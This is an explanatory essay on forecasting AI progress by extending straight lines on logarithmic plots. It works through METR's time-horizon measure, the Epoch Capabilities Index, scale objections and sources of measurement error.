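# Straight-line extrapolation on logarithmic plots in AI forecasting: the objections and the defence

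## How a straight line on a logarithmic plot becomes a forecast

Trend extrapolation means fitting a line or curve to past measurements of a quantity and extending it into the future. In AI forecasting, the quantity is usually the computing power used to train a model, a score on tests of ability, or the length of the tasks a model can complete. Forecasters often plot these quantities on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, and read future dates off the extended line.

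The best-known plot of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the capabilities of AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the plot with helping to set off calls for a slowdown of AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. Critics dispute nearly every part of the procedure, from what the vertical axis measures to whether growth that depends on ever larger spending can continue. Defenders regard the extended line as the default and think a forecaster should depart from it only for a stated reason.

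### Logarithmic scales and the log-linear model

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, rather than equal differences as on an ordinary scale, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. A quantity that doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, makes larger and larger jumps on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale it rises by the same distance each year and so forms a straight line. Growth at any constant percentage rate also gives a straight line, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For example, multiplying a quantity by 1.05 every month adds log 1.05 to its logarithm every month.

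Write h for the quantity and t for time. The model behind the straight line is

log h = a + b·t

where a sets the height of the line and b its slope. A quantity that follows this equation is on a log-linear trend. With natural logarithms, it doubles each time b·t grows by ln 2 (about 0.693), so its doubling time is (ln 2)/b. Forecasters usually estimate a and b by least squares, which means choosing the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. Since those distances are logarithmic, a point at twice the fitted value is an equally large miss whether the fitted value is two seconds or two hours.

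Small differences in doubling time matter more than they may seem to. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every three and a half months grows about 11-fold.

### What forecasters put on the vertical axis

The oldest of the three lines tracks training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. Kwa and colleagues recount that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, in an OpenAI article, observed that training compute had doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, later extended the series. Compute has the advantage of being countable, but it is an input, so a forecaster who wants to predict what future models will be able to do also needs to know how performance relates to compute.

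Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure performance directly. Their weakness for forecasting is that a percentage score cannot exceed 100. A single benchmark gives a usable trend only from when models fail nearly all of it until they pass nearly all of it, and Kwa and colleagues note that this period keeps getting shorter.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, gets around the ceiling by combining the model's results on many benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian class it as an application of item response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together, from the record of who passed which items. Models that were never run on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models whose results link their benchmarks. However, a point of ECI corresponds to nothing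 outside the benchmarks. In models of this family, the log-odds of success rise in proportion to ability, so the score already behaves like a logarithm, and forecasters plot it on a linear axis. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses ECI as one of four measures to judge whether progress has sped up.

METR's measure, the time horizon, uses much of the same statistics but expresses ability in hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. The hours measure the task's difficulty, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them side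 by side.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR begins with a task suite, the set of test tasks from which it estimates the horizons. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person between one and 30 seconds. One task, which takes about three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster.

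To measure how long the tasks take people, METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them and timed the attempts. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the ordinary average taken on the logarithmic scale. For 21 tasks with no successful timings, they used researchers' estimates.

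Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. METR estimates the horizon from these results in two steps.

The first step takes one model at a time and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task (no longer the calendar date), h and β are fitted for each model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is exactly as long as h, the difference of the logarithms is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. This logistic curve describes how a single model's success varies with task length, and has no bearing on whether progress over time follows an S-curve.

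Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, the curve gives it an 80% chance of success at 24 minutes, 50% at two hours and about 12% at 20 hours. These percentages are averages over many tasks. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

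In the second step, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by least squares. The 2025 data ran from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with 110 minutes. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. These two models provide a rough check. The horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in the about 2,250 days between their releases, which is one doubling every 193 days. The fitted line is slightly less steep because o3 lay above it.

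Release dates are used only in this second step. Nguyen and Fithian point this out because it means nothing in the estimation forces the points onto a line. They criticise how METR estimates individual horizons and propose other estimates, but they do not challenge the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

METR has since enlarged the original suite, TH1.0. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This was still not enough by May 2026, when METR put a warning on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite's next version is TH2.

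### From the line to a date

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work for one person. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/27, or about 6.2, and the base-2 logarithm of that factor gives the number of doublings, 2.63. At 3.6 months each, they take about 9.5 months, so the forecast is early September 2027. With the older doubling time of 207 days, they take about 18 months, and the forecast is May 2028.

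An error in the level of the line changes the forecast date little. If the true horizon today were a tenth of the measured one, 2.7 hours instead of 27, the line would need another 3.3 doublings, and the date would slip by a year. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they wrote that, even if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend led in under a decade to agents that could complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks. An error in the slope is more serious, because its effect grows with the length of the extrapolation. Each month of error in the doubling time moves the date by one month for every doubling still to go.

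Kwa and colleagues set the target of 167 hours, or one month of work, in their 2025 paper. They chose a month partly because new employees begin to be useful at about that point, and partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month for a task would also exceed people at writing large applications or founding companies. Their central estimate for when AI would reach the target was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. With the same doubling time, a forecast that started from o3's own 110 minutes in April 2025, rather than from the lower value on the fitted line, would have given December 2028.

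Kwa and colleagues called this exercise "naively extrapolating" and made it conditional on their results generalising to real software work. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from that condition and from possible changes in the trend, neither of which the interval covers. Still, in a note that METR published nine months later, one of the paper's main authors named the long-run slope and the date at which the line reaches 167 hours as the most important numbers to estimate, ahead of the horizon of any particular model. The author gave that date as 2030.

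In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for straight lines with fewer reservations in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that became one of the most widely read forecasts of its time. Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and estimated that larger training runs and better algorithms each added about half an order of magnitude a year. Aschenbrenner extended this trend to 2027 and found it "strikingly plausible" that models would by then do the work of an AI researcher, writing that this belief "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

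After METR's paper appeared, its plot became the usual starting point for forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's scenario has the trend speeding up rather than continuing in a straight line. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to both straight-line and accelerating forecasts, arguing that they greatly overstate the length of the tasks AI completes in real research work.

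A more cautious approach is to start with the line and then adjust. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes doing this in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours.

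Anyone who reads a date off the unadjusted line makes six assumptions. The first is that equal steps up the vertical axis are equal amounts of progress, so that going from 27 hours to 54 is the same sort of advance as going from 27 minutes to 54. The second is that the measurements are good enough to fix the slope. However, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) acknowledges that results grow more sensitive to analysis choices as models near the top of the suite, and ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) points out that the method treats uncertain human times as exactly known. The third is that the years that supply the points are a fair guide to the years ahead. The fourth is that growth stays exponential until the target date, without levelling off into an S-curve or speeding up. The fifth is that compute, money, data and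 research labour keep growing as they did while the trend formed. The sixth is that those inputs keep turning into capability at the same rate, whether or not anyone can explain why.

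## Whether equal steps on the vertical axis are equal amounts of progress

Whether a series forms a straight line depends on the scale of the axis as well as the series. Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every year. The table shows the same five values on three scales.

| Scale | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
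| Base-2 logarithm of the hours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Square root of that logarithm | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 |

The steps grow when the vertical axis is in hours, so the plot curves upwards. They are equal on a logarithmic scale. They shrink when the axis shows the square root of the logarithm, so the plot curves downwards and progress appears to be slowing. Anyone can do the same to any series that rises continuously. If y(t) is the series, its inverse function g gives the time at which the series reached each value. Plotting g(y) instead of y gives a straight line, because g(y(t)) = t. Squaring the values of g(y) then bends the line upwards, and taking their square roots bends it downwards.

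A straight line on a plot is informative only if there is some reason, apart from the line itself, to use the plot's scale. Statisticians call a scale on which equal differences stand for equal amounts an interval scale. Celsius is one, since going from 1 to 2 degrees is as much warming as from 2 to 3. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability meets this standard. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

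A forecaster needs an interval scale of ability to say that AI progress is steady or speeding up, but not to predict when the time horizon will reach 167 hours. Redrawing the curve on another scale moves the past points and the target together, so the curve still reaches the target on the same date. The forecaster has to assume only that the horizon, in hours, will keep growing by a constant percentage. Critics can dispute that assumption, but changing the axis isn't enough; they need evidence about tasks or models.

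### Why percentage scores bend near the ceiling

Benchmark scores are the clearest case of a scale that creates a bend. Item-response theory, on which the ECI draws, begins with a formula for the chance that a test-taker gets an item right. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the formula is

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is the logistic function. Take a benchmark whose questions all have difficulty 0, and models whose ability rises by exactly one unit a year, from −4 to 4. Their scores are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Ability never slows down, yet the score gains 23 points in the year after it passes 50% and only three in the last year. A small gain in ability raises the score in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.02 at 98%. Even if ability grew faster every year, the score would flatten as it neared 100%.

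In principle, taking the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), turns these scores back into equal yearly steps. Real benchmarks complicate this, because guessing earns about 25% on four-option questions and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks take one to three years to saturate. Developers can make a benchmark last longer by including questions of very different difficulty. But then few of the questions lie near any one level of ability, which makes the results noisier, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains.

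The ECI applies the same logistic function to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, modelled the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores on it rise with capability. They estimated all three from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and recent models get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so placing all these models on one scale takes a chain of overlapping benchmarks between the two.

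The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI currently sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, 130 points and GPT-5 150. But Ho and colleagues used no release dates in the fit, so the method did not force the trend to be straight. The capability of leading models still rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year on the researchers' original scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

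### Whether the ECI's units are equal

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the units are equal only because the index assumes a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and going from 27% to 88% counts as three, because those are the distances on that curve. Another curve would give other distances, and the data cannot show which is right. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was practically the same (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.864 for one and 0.868 for the other). Lewis accepts that a different curve would change the details of the index but leave its overall rise much the same.

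The second, more important assumption is that the curves of all benchmarks have the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. If AI progress slowed down but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores on the new benchmarks would still climb quickly. The slopes α are meant to correct for this, and they do if the curves share a shape. Lewis doubts that the curves of very different kinds of tests would. Without this assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

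On Ho and colleagues' index, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less striking, or that sparse data made the oldest models' scores unreliable. Lewis takes the mismatch as a sign that the units do not measure impressiveness. Epoch AI's own description of the index invokes impressions as a standard, although they are a poor one to test an index against.

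Lewis applies the same reasoning to the 2024 acceleration, which Epoch AI found on several measures and linked to the arrival of reasoning models. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and they concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. METR's suite has a similar change in content, from tasks that take seconds to longer ones. If both measures switched to more sensitive tests just as reasoning models appeared, the tests would account for part of the acceleration. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, since the fitted slopes may have corrected for the change as intended.

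### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Time horizons have a real unit, hours, but METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's results for 26 AIs and the 228 tasks of TH1.1, which form 79 families of similar tasks. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

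log-odds of success = α_j − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α_j is the ability of AI j, t is the human time, and β is a slope common to all the AIs. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that is made of polynomial pieces and never falls as tasks get longer. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to a logistic curve like METR's.

METR had also tried splines, fitting a separate one for each AI, but a simpler model predicted best in its tests: a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI. Nguyen and Fithian used this model as their baseline for comparison. They fitted one f for all 26 AIs, so every result helped determine its shape. They also fitted a second version, in which each task has its own difficulty, scattered around f, and tasks in the same family tend to deviate in the same direction. This version accounts for the tendency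 of an AI's repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. All attempts agreed in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed in about 60%.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the models using cross-validation, which tests a model on data that was not used to fit it. They divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. Splitting a family between groups would have made prediction too easy, because the fitting data would have included near-copies of the tasks being predicted. Both spline models beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For most individual AIs the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the splines comes from the pooled results.

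The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a 30-minute task is on average barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one.

A tenfold rise in the horizon does not always take the same gain in ability. An AI's horizon is the task length at which difficulty matches its ability, so where difficulty hardly rises with length, a small gain in ability raises the horizon a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tasks ten times longer are usually 2 units harder in log-odds, but that 30-minute tasks are only 0.4 units harder than three-minute ones. An AI with a three-minute horizon then already completes 40% of 30-minute tasks, and a gain of 0.4 units raises its horizon to 30 minutes. It then completes only 12% of five-hour tasks and needs another 2 units, five times the previous gain, to reach a five-hour horizon.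 Both tenfold rises have the same height on METR's plot.

The correction mainly affects AIs of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, all the models give nearly the same curves, so current forecasts would start from almost the same horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities α_j directly, choosing the zero and the unit that brought them closest to METR's horizons on the logarithmic scale. The two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996), and the abilities matched METR's published horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. Their explanation is that an AI's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, and the flat stretch covers only some of them. It may therefore be better to read METR's plot as showing ability on its tasks, with hours as approximate labels. That reading weakens any claim about what a given number of hours means, but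 it strengthens the case for the straight line, because each unit of α_j raises an AI's log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, and progress has been roughly linear on this scale too.

Nguyen and Fithian's result is more troubling for extrapolation. They see no reason to assume that f stays straight beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. If f were flat from 30 to 167 hours (a month of work), a small gain in ability would extend the horizon to a month. If f were steep over that range, the horizon could stall even while ability kept rising at its old rate.

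### One picture on two axes

Lewis begins with two charts that seem to disagree. The ECI rises in a gentle straight line, which suggests steady improvement, while time horizons plotted in hours shoot upwards. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Ho and colleagues had already found the conversion between the two. Across models with both measurements, they fitted

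time horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. If C rises by 0.55 a year, the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, and so doubles about every four months. Steady growth in the index and exponential growth in hours are thus two descriptions of the same progress.

The raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, rises much as the logarithm of the horizon does. Lewis estimates that six more percentage points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. A commenter on shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, but that Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The commenter added that a sceptic with only the raw scores could say that a year of dramatically increasing investment had added another 10%.

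So few points make such a difference because the tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours, or 16.7 doublings. If they were spread evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the horizon would add about six percentage points to the share of the suite within reach.

shash42 went further and suggested that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from METR's use of a logistic curve. As evidence, shash42 recovered the trend from each model's overall accuracy, without using any information about which tasks it had passed. A METR employee, speaking personally, answered by replacing the logistic curve with a straight line, and the horizons still grew exponentially. Another commenter had dropped the fixed curve altogether, estimating success rates only from tasks of similar length, and found a similar trend with wider error margins. The employee traced the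 exponential to two other facts: the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and raw scores on them have risen at a roughly constant rate. METR chose the spread of lengths, but it did not choose the rise in scores. Had models stopped making progress on longer tasks, the line would have flattened.

Lewis accepts the pattern as an empirical finding but explains it differently. Research finds that the times people take over test questions roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that a less able person takes longer by a constant factor. Lewis infers that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then appear as exponential growth in hours, which would reflect how people complete tasks more than how AI improves. The logarithm of the horizon would be a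 better measure of ability than the horizon itself. METR put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. Lewis finds it absurd to treat ability as proportional to hours, because this one update would then be a greater advance than everything in AI up to and including Opus 4.5.

In the comments under shash42's post, an author of METR's paper replied to an earlier, shorter version of this argument. The author said that METR had built its task suite to cover a wide range of lengths, and that the empirical work was to show that success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer. The author added that not every benchmark would produce this result. Many of the others METR examined covered a narrower range of lengths, and on some of them length was a poor predictor of difficulty for models. But the author agreed that the time a task takes a human probably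 grows exponentially with an intuitive rating of its complexity, because a task at one level consists of several tasks from the level below. For example, getting groceries means driving to the shop, shopping and driving back.

The author also saw no reason why an AI with twice the horizon should feel twice as good. Its user would have to step in half as often, but would have about twice as much code to understand each time, and the failures would be more complicated. The author would not be surprised if, on tasks much longer than the AI's horizon, doubling the horizon made work only about 1.2 times faster. METR's author and Lewis therefore have similar views on what a doubling means. Neither disputes the finding that horizons in hours have grown exponentially, or treats a doubling as twice the ability.

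Lewis finds only a loose link between the length of tasks an AI can take on and actual productivity. This weakens the argument that hours matter in themselves, which is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI that can take on tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) likewise warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. To work out how much a given horizon speeds up research, METR would need to measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

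The note is even more cautious about horizons of months or years. As of January 2026, every task in METR's suite was self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. None of the tasks had the AI exchange several messages with a person. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that an AI can carry out a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do so alone, and the suite can't be used to tell which.

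## How the plot hides noise

Measurement errors look smaller on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one. METR's plot has to cover everything from GPT-2's two seconds to the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report for the best public models, a ratio of 48,600, or 4.7 powers of ten. An error bar that reaches a factor of two in each direction spans a fourfold range, or 0.6 powers of ten, which is about 13% of the plot's height. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, but the bar fills only about 22% of the plot's height. It would fill 69% of a linear axis from zero to 27 hours.

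A main author on METR's original paper wrote that they had no idea whether this model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Error bars had usually extended a factor of about two each way, but they widened as models neared the longest tasks in the suite. Cotra reports that by March 2026 the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had no task longer than 30 hours, so the part of the interval above that depends on the shape of the fitted curve, not on observed successes or failures.

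Gaps between neighbouring models are often smaller than these errors. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than the separate estimates, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. Even so, METR's author thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is just below the previous best or 20% above it. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found the same problem on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, where neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the tests that grade them.

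Logarithmic charts are hard to read correctly even without error bars. In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2021) showed laypeople the same COVID-19 data on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Those who saw the logarithmic axis predicted growth less accurately and considered the disease less dangerous. An earlier version, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, reported that education reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support for Confinement*, Sevi and colleagues (2020) found that the axis made no difference to the policies people supported, but this does not measure how well they read the chart.

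An error bar on a logarithmic axis represents a ratio, and *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) tested how well people estimate ratios from charts. Groups of 26 or 27 people used different chart designs for data that covered many powers of ten. People read single values from a logarithmic axis about as accurately as from three alternative designs, but they estimated ratios between values better with two of those alternatives. Familiarity with logarithmic scales made little or no difference. Someone could therefore read 4 hours 49 minutes correctly off METR's plot and still not notice that the interval around it covers an elevenfold range.

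### Why R² is high for almost any strong trend

A high R² does not mean that the noise is small. R² compares the scatter around the line with the total variation in the data, and a steep line over a long period creates a great deal of variation by itself. For models released at even intervals,

R² ≈ (L²/12) / (L²/12 + s²)

where L is how far the line rises over the whole period and s is the standard deviation of the points around it, both in powers of ten. The term L²/12 is the variance of points spread evenly along the line. Suppose models typically miss the line by a factor of two, so that s is 0.3. Over the full range of METR's plot, L is 4.7 and R² is 0.95. Over a stretch in which the horizon grows only tenfold, L is 1 and R² is 0.48. The slope and the noise are the same in both cases.

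A high R² also does not show that a straight line is the right curve. If the logarithm of the horizon rose with the square of time, growth would keep accelerating, but a straight line fitted to the points would still have an R² of about 0.94.

The same effect appears in another of METR's fits, which relates models' average success on a task to the logarithm of the task's length and has an R² of 0.83. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 objected that the line seemed to fit only the tasks that take people less than a minute, and that the longer tasks would give a very different, almost vertical line. A commenter removed the shortest tasks and fitted the line again. The slope barely changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling of task length, but R² fell to 0.51. So shash42 was wrong about the slope, but the wide range of task lengths had raised the original R² considerably.

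### Where the errors come from

In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its software, METR reviewed the main sources of error in its time horizons. The table lists each source's estimated effect on the 50% horizons of recent models. The last column converts each effect into months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Months of progress |
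|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | 3.6 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves | Up to 2.2 |
| Public tasks | 40% lower without them for Opus 4.6; mostly within 5–10% for other models | 2.7 for Opus 4.6 |
| Noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower; anything from 0% to 60% is possible | 1.9 (0 to 4.8) |
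| Regularization mistake, since corrected | Up to 20% lower after the correction | Up to 1.2 |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of noise in its horizon estimates, and it is the one that the published confidence intervals cover. METR calculates these intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data, allowing repeats, and re-estimates the horizon from each draw. When a few tasks decide the result, the estimates vary widely from draw to draw.

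shash42 showed how few tasks that can be. Most progress at the frontier in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. If a model went from always failing one of them to always completing it, its success rate on the 14 would rise by seven percentage points. On a typical METR curve, success near the 50% mark falls by about 15 points when tasks become twice as long. If no other tasks affected the fit, this one task would lengthen the horizon by about 40%.

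Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon when METR published its paper. It completed almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because it completed none of those that take two to four hours. Only six tasks were in that longer range, and most were cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had been careful about training the model in cybersecurity, because the skill can be misused. The topics of the tasks are also public, so a developer could raise a model's score by training on similar material, even unintentionally. One commenter replied that the evidence for exponential growth also includes six years of models and similar trends in other datasets.

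A model may also have seen the answers to public tasks, which make up about 15% of TH1.1. These include all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When METR left the public tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is generally good at this type of problem, and attributes the drop to the small number of tasks.

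The logistic success curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task, but real models occasionally do. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. A failure that the curve gave a 0.1% chance lowers the natural logarithm of that probability by 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a failure given a 10% chance. A few failures on easy tasks are therefore enough to make the fitted curve much shallower. Because there are no tasks above 30 hours to constrain the other end, a shallower curve for a strong model crosses the 50% mark at a longer task length.

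In a demonstration, METR changed every result of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

The regularization mistake had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software chose each curve by how well it fit the data, minus a penalty that grew with the square of the slope β. Statisticians often add such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. That tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend over time a little too steep.

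### How well METR knows the human times

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, so it used an expert's estimate of their length. The share is much larger among long tasks. In a comment on *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR said that around five of the 30 longest tasks had human timings. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without timings within a factor of four.

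Even if these errors are random, they do not simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated. The highest of many readings from an unreliable thermometer is probably too high for the same reason. A model that completes these overestimated tasks is then recorded as completing longer tasks than it has.

To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the human times, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extended the relationship back to zero noise. The correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but barely changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The method is itself an uncertain extrapolation, since adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. When METR applied the correction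 to private tasks only, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes, just inside the published interval.

Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, objects to how METR chose the people it timed on the tasks. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. Most of the original suite's longer tasks came from a set of 97, for which METR had 286 successful timings, or about three per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise to software engineers as a whole, let alone to humans in general, from so few people drawn from one social network. The sample also had too few specialists. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers worked 5 to 18 times faster than the testers it had hired.

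METR agrees that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job, because its testers lack the background that a professional has. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. This answers the complaint about what the hours mean, but not the one about sample size.

### Errors that shift the whole line

The main reply to all these criticisms is that an error in the level of the line moves a forecast much less than an error in its slope. If every human time is too long by a factor c, the corrected trend is still exponential with the same doubling time, but it reaches any target log₂ c doublings later. If METR's engineers were the right standard and every horizon were 5 to 18 times too long, a forecast with a doubling time of 3.6 months would come true 8 to 15 months later, which is a substantial delay.

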